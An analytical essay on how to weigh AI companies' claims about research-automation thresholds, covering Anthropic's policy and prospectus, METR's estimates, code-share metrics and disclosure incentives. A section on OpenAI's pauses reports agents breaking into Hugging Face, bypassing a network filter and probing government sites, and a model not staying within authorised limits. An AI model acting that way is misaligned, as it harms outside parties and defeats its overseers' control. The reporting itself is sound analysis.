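# How to tell real AI capability thresholds from promotional claims

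## What a capability threshold is and what would count as crossing it

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that is meant to trigger some change when an AI system reaches it. Developers of large AI models include these thresholds in their safety policies. They also publish figures that investors, customers and regulators use to try to judge how close the systems are to reaching them. The threshold that draws the most attention is the point at which AI systems markedly speed up the development of better AI systems. People outside the companies cannot observe this directly, so they infer it from public indicators, such as the share of a company's code that AI writes or the length of the tasks a model can finish.

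In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published two findings within a week that seem to conflict. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September, reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Five days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and its own risk judgements. The *System Card* (2026) said that the company's own measurements showed no sustained "AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in how fast it develops models.

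Both findings can be true because they concern different quantities. "Leads" is a grade on a scale that the research organisation Epoch AI devised. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. "Leads" is AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic assigned the grades from internal work records such as Slack messages. The grades describe who does the work, while the passage in the system card is about how fast the models improve.

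Suppose the work Claude leads used to take up 26% of the time needed to build a new model, Claude now does it instantly, and everything else takes as long as before. The new model then arrives in 74% of the time, which is about 1.35 times as fast and well short of double. The real effect could be larger, since Claude collaborates on most of the remaining work and may speed that up too. It could also be smaller, since supervision takes time and an experiment doesn't finish sooner because an AI submitted it. A 26% share is therefore compatible with either a doubling or hardly any speed-up. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the figure "the clearest indication yet" that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The figure indicates that AI takes part in that development, but it doesn't measure how much faster the development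 goes.

### A rule, a goal and a label

People use the word "threshold" for three things that differ in what follows from them.

A company can write a capability threshold into its safety framework so that crossing it triggers duties, as Anthropic does in its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that quotes the policy at length, lists what Anthropic plans to do once AI automates enough of its research. It would record all critical development activity, use AI to search for security threats and concerning behaviour by insiders (both people and AI systems), and systematically test whether its models have aims that their makers did not intend. The policy also includes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", so crossing a threshold may not stop development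 even when it triggers duties.

A company can change the thresholds it sets for its own models. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to be whether a model could significantly help people who want to build them. Under version 3.3 of the policy, it is whether a model can "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise". In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, pointed out that the new threshold is strictly harder to meet. He also objected that Anthropic's system card called the change a clarification, while the policy itself called it a revision. The same model could cross the old threshold but not the new one.

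A company's goal differs from a safety threshold because reaching the goal doesn't oblige the company to do anything. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set out to build an automated research intern and then, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher. The company defines the goal, decides when it has reached it, and announces the result. That announcement is good news for the company, while crossing a safety threshold is at best mixed news.

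Recursive self-improvement is the most common of the loosely defined labels. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds, "We are not there yet". Ghaffary defines it as a system that improves itself "with little to no help from humans". The definitions differ in a likely case, a laboratory where AI writes the code, runs the experiments and trains the model while a few people choose the direction. That AI would arguably meet Ghaffary's definition but plainly not Anthropic's. A headline that a company is "close to recursive self-improvement" therefore tells readers little unless they know how much human help the term allows.

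### What two frameworks require

Anthropic's policy sets two conditions for its automated research threshold, and meeting either one counts as crossing it. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, which the policy defines as two years of progress at the baseline rate happening in one year. Anthropic adds that this "is not the same idea" as doubling its researchers' productivity.

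Zinner lists several conditions for the doubling. Anthropic must compare the pace both with what it would expect without significant AI contributions and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without them. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast can be enough.

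Anthropic has since concluded that it met the threshold under that last condition. In July 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 5 met neither part of the test, and in September it judged the same of Opus 5.5. On 9 November it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it amended the prospectus for its stock-market listing to say that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The rule was therefore still in force in November 2026.

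There is good reason to count expected acceleration, because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is done, and a company that waits for them may act too late. But this leaves outsiders with little to check. According to Zinner, the amended prospectus does not name the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration. No measurement taken today could therefore prove the determination wrong.

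Outsiders can look at the pace of progress so far. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reported on eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. Its central estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

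When the numbers are this close to two, the verdict on the same models can depend on how the rule is worded. If the pace exactly doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. That can count under the policy, which only requires automation to explain a substantial part of a doubling. But the September system card uses the phrase "AI-attributable 2× acceleration", and a strict reader would say that 1.8 falls short of that.

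OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets different thresholds for AI self-improvement, called "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" if its effect equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. "Critical" means fully automated AI research. It can be indicated either by an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or by a whole model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company could therefore pass Anthropic's twofold threshold and still be far from OpenAI's fivefold one. OpenAI has revised its framework before, so any claim about one of its levels needs to include the edition.

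### From use to faster progress

The two frameworks set their thresholds at different points in a causal chain in which AI use increases output, higher output speeds up research, and faster research speeds up capability improvement. OpenAI's "High" level concerns how much researchers get done, near the start of the chain, while Anthropic's doubling concerns the pace of capability improvement, at the very end. Most published figures also come from the start, where counting is easy.

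Records of who did what, such as the 26% share, are evidence that AI is used. Showing that it increases output requires comparing output with AI against output without it. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain.

Faster research is harder to prove, because work from the steps that speed up piles up at the steps that don't. Anthropic found that people had trouble reviewing code as fast as Claude could write it, and that Claude's help produced more ideas than the company could pursue. A test of research speed therefore has to time whole projects, from the question to a result that others can use.

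The scores of successive models can show that capability is improving faster, but it is hard to tell whether AI is the cause. More computing power or more researchers can also make scores climb faster. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI caused the 2025 speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the more recent acceleration. Without evidence that rules out other explanations, faster-rising scores do not prove that AI caused the acceleration.

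How badly the steps convert into one another is plain from a dispute over a staff poll. In March 2026 the median of 130 Anthropic employees put their output with the model Claude Mythos Preview at about four times what it would have been without AI. Anthropic estimated that to double overall progress by this means, uplift (the extra that people get done with AI) would have to be roughly ten times larger than what it saw. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that conversion. On Redwood's guess, progress would already double if staff worked about five times faster, and a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about eight times. So a fourfold uplift is either a tenth of what a doubling needs or most of it, depending on whose conversion one accepts. (Redwood also doubts that the uplift was fourfold.)

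By October, staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were around twelve times as productive, in a year when the measured pace of AI progress roughly doubled. METR treats those estimates as very weak evidence because employees gave them little thought and an individual's productivity gain doesn't translate into an equal gain for the company. But even if every estimate were accurate, a reader who took the twelvefold figure as the increase in the pace of AI progress would have overestimated it by a factor of six.

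### A claim that could turn out false

A threshold claim is worth arguing about only if some result would count against it. Six things make that possible:

- A defined task. METR's finding of a doubled pace covers "well specified tasks", which are easy to score. It may not carry over to the choice of what to research.
- A reliability level. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, gives the length of task that a model completes half the time. A laboratory that hands over work unchecked needs far better odds than that.
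- The human help allowed. The same project can sit at AL3, where a person closely directs the AI, or at AL4, where a person only supervises, and either can appear in the press as work that AI "did".
- A comparison without AI. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's engineers already had coding agents for part of that time, which would make the later speed-up look too small. METR also warns that growth before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make it look too large.
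- A date. METR (2026), in its summary of tests on Claude Opus 5.5, asked separately whether the model would now dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing it. The answers can differ, because a model cannot speed up work that people finished before they had it.
- A result that would refute it, which the claimant names in advance.

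There has already been confusion about which date a claim refers to. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards no. In November Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the threshold "has already been crossed", in a post that appears in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Both views can be right because they are about different months, even though they look like a disagreement within METR.

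"AI is now speeding up its own development" is the sort of claim that fails on all six counts. It can be put in a form that somebody could check:

> Between October 2025 and October 2026, Anthropic's models gained at least twice as many points a year on a fixed index of benchmark scores as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Every model had the same tools and one attempt at each task. People chose the research projects and supervised the AI agents that worked on them. AI accounts for most of the increase, rather than growth in staff or computing power. The claim is false if the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is entirely below two, or if growth in staff and computing power explains more than half of the increase.

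This version is too long for a good headline, but evidence could show it to be false. METR's figures don't settle whether it is true. The estimate of 1.9 is just under the threshold, and the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends well to either side of it. The 80% that METR attributes to AI would satisfy the condition on causes if that number is right, but METR calls it very uncertain.

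## How much a company's own statement should change a reader's mind

Often the only public evidence for a claim, even a precisely worded one, is the company's own statement. How much that statement should change a reader's mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the company would make the statement if it were true divided by the probability that it would make it if it were false. If the ratio is one, the statement gives no information about whether it is true, because the company was equally likely to make it either way.

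Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has crossed some threshold, and the company then announces that it has. The reader guesses that the company would be 90% likely to announce this if it had crossed the threshold and 60% likely if it hadn't. (These probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often AI companies make such announcements falsely.) Out of 100 such companies, 20 would have crossed the threshold, and 18 of those would announce it. Of the 80 that hadn't, 48 would announce it anyway. So 18 of the 66 announcements would be true, and the reader's estimate should rise from 20% to about 27%.

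Suppose instead that an outside auditor examines the company's records and reports that it crossed the threshold. If such auditors report a crossing 80% of the time when it's real and 10% of the time when it isn't, they would report one for 16 of the 20 companies that crossed and eight of the 80 that didn't. The reader should then give the claim a probability of 16 in 24, or about 67%.

The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The announcement's ratio of 1.5 raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.375, and the audit's ratio of 8 raises them from 0.25 to 2.

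The company in this example is more likely than the auditor to report a real crossing. Its statement counts for less only because its motive to speak also makes it likely to report a false one, which pulls the ratio towards one. A reader who dismisses the claim because the company profits from it also makes a mistake, since the claim should still raise the reader's estimate from 20% to 27%.

A company's silence can be stronger evidence than its statement. On the same numbers, only two of the 20 companies that crossed the threshold say nothing, compared with 32 of the 80 that didn't. If a company this eager to talk says nothing, the reader's belief that it crossed the threshold should fall to about 6%.

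Repeating a claim adds very little support for it. If the same internal estimate appears in a blog post, a system card, an interview and a prospectus, a reader who multiplies the odds by 1.5 each time will go from 20% to 56% on a single piece of evidence.

### Choosing the figure afterwards

A company can mislead with accurate numbers through selective disclosure, choosing the metric, starting date or baseline after it has seen the data. Suppose it tracks twenty independent measures of AI progress, and each has a 5% chance of looking impressive even though the threshold is still far off. The chance that at least one looks impressive is then 64%. If the company names one measure in advance, and that measure has an 80% chance of looking impressive once the threshold has been crossed, an impressive result has a likelihood ratio of 16 (80% divided by 5%). If the company can instead pick the best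 of the twenty afterward, the ratio is at most about 1.6 (100% divided by 64%).

Anthropic's accounts illustrate how much the baseline matters. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports revenue of $16,956 million for the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times the $1,382 million of a year earlier. Revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, after rising 144% from the first to the second. A writer could truthfully report these figures as explosive growth or as a sharp slowdown.

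The first public version of Anthropic's prospectus had no third-quarter results and a blank table of contractual obligations. Investors could see both gaps because accounting rules fix the periods and line items before anyone knows the results. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, the June accounts would have gone out of date on 13 November, so Anthropic would have had to add the September quarter to complete its offering after that, even if the results were poor. Readers could tell from the blank table that a number existed and was missing.

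The economist Paul Milgrom showed in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) that if a seller can withhold facts but can't lie about them, and buyers know which facts the seller has, buyers will assume the worst about anything withheld. Sellers with anything better than the worst news then have a reason to disclose it, so almost everything comes out. The argument fails when buyers don't know which facts the seller has. Readers of an AI company's blog are usually in that position. They see a benchmark score or the share of code written by AI, but they can't tell what else the company measured.

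### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much such messages can convey. Its leading example fits a company's claims about research automation. Suppose the true level of automation lies between 0 (none) and 1 (complete), with every point equally likely. The company knows the true level and wants readers to believe it is 0.1 higher. Readers know about this bias and want their belief to be accurate. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between what readers believe and what that side wants them to believe.

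Exact reports can't be credible here, because the company wants readers to believe a figure 0.1 above the true one. A company at 0.5 would report 0.6, readers would subtract 0.1, and the company would exaggerate further. At most two messages can be credible, and they amount to "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". Readers who hear the low message settle on 0.15, the middle of its range, and readers who hear the high message settle on 0.65. A company exactly at 0.3 would like them to believe 0.4, which is halfway between, so it has no reason to prefer either message. A company above 0.3 sends the high message, which is honest but covers everything from modest to complete automation. If the company wanted to shift belief by 0.25 or more, no message would convey anything.

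A company's statement can be informative even when its interests differ from the reader's, but only in rough terms. For example, a company may be credible when it says "AI now contributes substantially to our research" but not when it gives an exact percentage.

Actions can convey more than statements, but being expensive isn't enough to make an action informative. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence imagined that some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2, and that employers can't tell them apart. Each unit of schooling costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. The more productive workers get the schooling because it costs them 0.75 and raises their pay by 1. The others don't, because it would cost them 1.5. Schooling therefore identifies the more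 productive workers, even if it teaches them nothing, because it costs the less productive workers more.

Opening internal records to an outside evaluator comes close to meeting Spence's condition, because the inspection would hurt a company more if its claim were false. A large advertising campaign doesn't meet it, because the campaign costs the same whether the claim is true or false.

### Reasons to overstate and to understate

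Investors have been rewarding AI companies for expected progress. On 10 November 2026, the day Anthropic said it had met its automated research threshold, it set a price range of $70 to $78 a share for its stock-market listing. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases in the same filing, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Commitments that large, against revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, make sense only to people who expect enormous growth.

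Faster AI research is part of what Anthropic's investors were buying. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the original prospectus closely and concluded that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, without which Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals. An investor who accepts that plan will see a statement that AI is dramatically speeding up research as a sign that the plan is working, even under the heading "Risk Factors".

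Anthropic then sold the shares at $83, above its price range, and they opened at $111.50, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Many things move a share price, so this doesn't show that investors rewarded the declaration, but it gives no sign that the declaration deterred them. Researchers choosing an employer have similar reasons to favour the company that seems to be ahead, especially if it pays them partly in shares.

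Companies also have reasons to understate. Crossing the threshold brings Anthropic extra duties, and a company in a race might prefer to find that it hasn't crossed it yet. Alarming statements can also attract regulators. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic told investors a serious incident at any AI company could bring "sweeping regulatory responses". Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger in its first public filing to sound as much like a normal business as possible.

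A company can also understate its progress unintentionally. *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch report, describes Anthropic's admission that it hadn't always recognised significant acceleration promptly and might miss it again. Staff surveys can likewise understate what a model does.

Critics see other motives in the warnings. One is regulatory capture, the use of regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain, for instance through rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X in October 2025 that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A month later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar charge about Anthropic's report of a cyberattack carried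 out with Claude, saying such reports were meant to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Another suggested motive is marketing. The journalist Brian Merchant argued in a 2023 *Los Angeles Times* column, *Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be*, that talk of apocalyptic power advertises how powerful the product is.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to the accusation of regulatory capture in a public statement that October. He pointed to SB 53, a California transparency law that Anthropic had supported, which exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. A company that wanted to crush start-ups would be unlikely to support that exemption. The exemption is a weaker answer to LeCun, because Meta, then the best-known American developer of open models, had revenue far above the limit.

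Neither side's argument settles whether the warnings are accurate. A company might warn about powerful AI because it fears the consequences, because it hopes to gain from the fear, or both. Since it could gain, it may well issue warnings even when the danger is small. Its warnings therefore deserve less weight, but the possible motive is not evidence that the danger is small.

Amodei's call for a slowdown shows how to apply this. In September 2026, two months before the offering, he wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. Mowshowitz took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would admit embedded outside evaluators whether or not other companies did, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. On that reading, the company risked little by calling for a slowdown, while the promise about evaluators could hurt it if its claims are false. On the first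 day of trading, Amodei went further and promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure", Hindustan Times reports. He gave no date or test, so the promise will become evidence only when keeping it means holding back a model that customers want.

### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

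In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. The paused training was meant to prepare its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

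In September, OpenAI began a broader pause, covering most training and testing of its most capable models. Accounts of the cause differ. In *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent that had got around a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. In *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer. Days later, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests.

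These acts cost OpenAI more than a blog post would have. But as signs of capability they fail Spence's condition, because delaying a strong product costs a company more than delaying a weak one. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so if GPT-6.1 was only slightly better, shelving it cost little. A company might also stop because it needs the computing power elsewhere, has to repair its test environment anyway, expects another break-in to bring lawsuits and investigations, or wants to look careful before it sells shares. Several of these could be true at once, and the public reports don't show which.

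The pauses are better evidence that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate than that AI has taken over much of its research. Suppose OpenAI would pause with 50% probability if its safeguards were inadequate for its agents and 5% if they were adequate. The likelihood ratio is then 10, and a reader who began at 20% should now put the chance of inadequate safeguards at about 71%. The same reader might put the chance of a pause at 30% if AI has taken over much of the research and 20% if it hasn't. That would raise a 20% estimate only to 27%, as little as the announcement did in the first example. These probabilities are again illustrative, but the ratios should differ because an agent can escape from a test environment without being able to run a research project, and a company can automate its research with agents that stay contained.

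Records of how OpenAI used its computers during the pauses would help show how much it gave up. Pausing was a real sacrifice if expensive machines sat idle, but a much smaller one if OpenAI used them to serve customers.

### What securities law adds

A company can face legal penalties for false claims that it could otherwise make with little consequence. The risk depends on where the company makes the claim and how specific it is.

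A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 allows investors to sue if that document contains an untrue statement of an important fact, or omits one that readers need to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove the company intended to deceive them. Directors and underwriters are also liable unless they show they investigated with reasonable care, which gave the 22 banks on the cover of Anthropic's prospectus a reason to check it. Investors who sue over a blog post usually rely on the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which requires them to show intent or recklessness.

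The SEC doesn't vouch for the contents of a prospectus. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". SEC staff do review drafts and, as National Law Review explains, may ask a company to substantiate its business claims. They could have challenged any claim that remains after that review, but its presence doesn't show that they did.

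Opinions and forecasts are harder to challenge in court than statements of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out wrong. The company can still be liable if it omits facts about the basis for the opinion and so misleads a reasonable investor. Courts also tend to dismiss vague optimism as "puffery", too general for any investor to rely on. A company therefore takes a greater legal risk by writing that AI has halved the length of its research projects than by writing that AI is transforming research, so the specific claim deserves more weight.

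Congress gave forecasts further protection in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. A public company can often defeat a private lawsuit over a forecast if it labelled the statement as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings. The Act excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so Anthropic could not rely on it for its prospectus. There, Anthropic cited an estimate that AI would have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031 and called the estimate probably too low, as described in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Anthropic still had some protection under an older doctrine, "bespeaks caution", which lets courts excuse a forecast that comes with specific warnings. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, its future forecasts can qualify for the Act's stronger protection, which gives readers slightly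 less reason to trust them than those in the prospectus.

US authorities have punished false claims about AI. In March 2024 the SEC announced penalties totalling $400,000 against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for claiming to use AI in ways they didn't. In January 2025 it found that Presto Automation had misled investors by claiming that its drive-through ordering system removed the need for people to take orders, when people had to step in on the vast majority of them. Three months later the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with raising more than $42 million on the claim that AI completed customers' purchases. They allege that human contractors did the work.

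Presto's claim is the closest of these to the statement that AI "leads" a share of a laboratory's research, since both are about how much of a job still needs people. But a misleading figure about research would be much harder to prove, because an investigator can count drive-through orders, while an AI company grades its own research projects and keeps the records.

Liability also discourages a company from exaggerating its achievements while encouraging it to list many dangers, because the list protects it against investors who later complain that they weren't warned. Anthropic's section on risk factors ran to 69,800 words and Meta's to 15,600, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The section for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, ran to 50,400 words, although nobody expects its products to escape human control. Jay Ritter, who studies share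 offerings at the University of Florida, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common. The presence of a frightening warning in a prospectus is therefore weak evidence that the company thinks the danger is likely.

Changes in wording are more informative. In the 26 October version, Anthropic warned that AI's contribution to its research could carry progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Rijo reports that on 2 November the company added that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Eight days later, it said it had met the definition.

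Anthropic's blog posts from earlier in the year differ in emphasis from its prospectus. The company confidentially submitted a draft registration statement on 1 June, so an offering was already pending when it published *When AI builds itself* and its September measurements. Those posts gave figures for what Claude had done and were mostly about present use. The final prospectus doesn't contradict them, but in it Anthropic presented the acceleration as a danger to the business and disclosed that it expected enough acceleration to meet a formal threshold.

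No such comparison is possible for OpenAI yet, because the company has published no prospectus. Parekh (2026) wrote in the industry newsletter *AI* in late October that OpenAI had filed by June but that its offering was now expected in 2027.

Anthropic's change from "may imminently meet" to "met" could reflect legal caution rather than a breakthrough in those eight days. In a 2021 case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, federal appeals judges in California, where Anthropic is based, ruled that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as something that could happen when it already has. Once Anthropic's staff thought the company might have met the definition, "may" carried more legal risk than "met", so its lawyers had a reason to prefer "met" even if the evidence was borderline.

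The declaration still deserves more weight than a blog post would, because Anthropic made it in a document for which it is liable without proof of intent. But the company had commercial and legal reasons to make the declaration even in a borderline case, and it gave no measurement that an outsider could repeat. The declaration's likelihood ratio is probably closer to the announcement's in the first example than to the audit's.

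## What the share of code written by AI measures

A code share is the percentage of an organisation's new code that it attributes to AI. Google reported a share of 75% in April 2026, and Anthropic reported more than 80% in May. Each figure depends on several choices about what to count, and the companies have published few of these choices.

### How a company arrives at the figure

A company first has to decide which code counts. Programmers keep code in repositories, which are shared stores with a record of every change. After people or automated tools review an engineer's proposed changes, the engineer merges them into the shared code. The company can limit its count to code that its staff merge into the repositories behind its products, or it can also include experiments and scripts that somebody runs once and throws away.

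The share also depends on the unit counted. Counting lines gives a long, routine change more weight than a short, difficult one, while counting whole changes gives them equal weight.

The company also needs a record of which code the AI wrote. A coding tool can log the lines it writes so that software can look for them later in the merged code, or it can label the changes it makes. Neither method records code that an engineer copies from a chat window. Labeling can also attribute a whole change to the AI when an engineer rewrote half of it.

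Ordinary software that involves no AI generates some of a company's code. The company can leave that code out of the total or count it as code that AI didn't write.

Suppose that in one week a team merges five changes. Engineers write four of them, 200 lines in all. An AI agent writes the fifth, which has 800 lines, and an engineer rewrites 100 of those before merging it. A conventional tool adds a 500-line file to one of the engineers' changes. The AI also writes 1,000 lines of scripts that nobody merges. The team's code share could then be any of these:

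| What the team counts | AI's part | Code share |
|---|---|---|
| Merged lines, without the generated file | 800 of 1,000 | 80% |
| The same, with rewritten lines credited to the engineer | 700 of 1,000 | 70% |
| Merged lines, with the generated file | 800 of 1,500 | 53% |
| Merged lines and scripts, without the generated file | 1,800 of 2,000 | 90% |
| Merged changes | 1 of 5 | 20% |

These numbers are invented, but Google's own figures have differed as widely. In *AI in Software Engineering at Google* (2024), Satish Chandra and Maxim Tabachnyk divided the number of characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions by the total of those characters and the ones typed by hand, leaving out pasted text. On this measure, AI supplied half of the code by mid-2024, but the share Google announced that October was about 25%.

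Two figures from October 2026 are even further apart. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, reported that AI wrote more than 75% of its production code. But in September people handed only 11.9% of pull requests (proposed batches of changes) entirely to an agent, up from 7.5% in April, according to an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). A change that an agent wrote almost entirely but an engineer had to correct would raise the first figure but not the second.

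### Anthropic's 80% and 90%

Anthropic has explained more of its method than Google has, though mostly in a footnote to *When AI builds itself*. Its figure of more than 80% is the share of lines of code merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more. Anthropic explains in the footnote that their estimate includes scripts and experimental code. It calls the measured figure more conservative for two further reasons: its attribution system misses some of the lines Claude writes, and the lines not attributed to Claude include generated files that no person wrote either. Anthropic doesn't describe how the system identifies Claude's lines, how many it misses, or how it attributes lines that an engineer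 has edited.

The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* uses the higher figure, an estimate from Anthropic's leadership, in its title. The article gives the measured share correctly and attributes the higher figure to the leadership, but a reader who sees only the title will mistake the estimate for a measurement.

### Why the companies can't be ranked

Google's figure for the share of its new code written by AI rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, describing this code as "AI-generated and approved by engineers". Particle News, a news aggregator, pointed out that Google hadn't defined the measure, so the 75%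 could refer to lines, accepted suggestions or merged changes.

Anthropic's 80% and Google's 75% are too close to establish that Anthropic was slightly ahead, since including scripts and experiments changes Anthropic's own figure by about ten percentage points. The two companies also write different code. Google maintains decades of software for search, advertising, phones and much else, and some of that work suits AI unusually well. Google said that engineers and AI agents completed one complex migration, in which existing code is moved to a new form, six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. A migration can rewrite a great many lines without adding a feature, and all of them may count as new code.

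Surveys define the share differently. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage developers in 2025. They estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). "Assisted" includes code that people largely wrote themselves, and the respondents were estimating from memory, so comparing their 42% with Google's 75% can't show how far Google is ahead of the rest of the industry.

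One company's figures over time are easier to compare, provided it counts code the same way each time. Google's rise from 25% to 75% is too large to dismiss as noise, but the kind of work counted as "AI-generated" may have changed over that period. The total includes both half-typed lines that an engineer lets AI complete and finished changes by an agent that an engineer approves.

In October 2026 Pichai played down the number, calling it "like meaningless" because AI now deeply influences every part of the code that Google touches, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. Influence is a looser test than authorship, and a company that applied it could report a share close to 100%. But he has a point, because a share above 90% can hardly rise further, however much the AI improves.

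### The same share at very different outputs

The share of code written by AI also doesn't measure how much code is produced. Suppose a company's engineers used to write 1 unit of code a month, and AI now writes 80% of the company's code. The company may still produce 1 unit a month, of which AI writes 0.8 and the engineers write 0.2. Or the engineers may still write 1 unit while AI adds another 4, making total output five times what it was.

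If people write *h* units of code and AI's share is *s*, total output is *h* / (1 − *s*). If people still write as much as they did before AI, a 50% share means twice the old output, 75% means four times and 90% means ten times. Google's rise from 50% to 75% could therefore have come with a doubling of its output, if people kept writing the same amount, or with no change, if they wrote half as much.

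Merged code per engineer at Anthropic, a measure of volume, was flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose eightfold by the second quarter of 2026.

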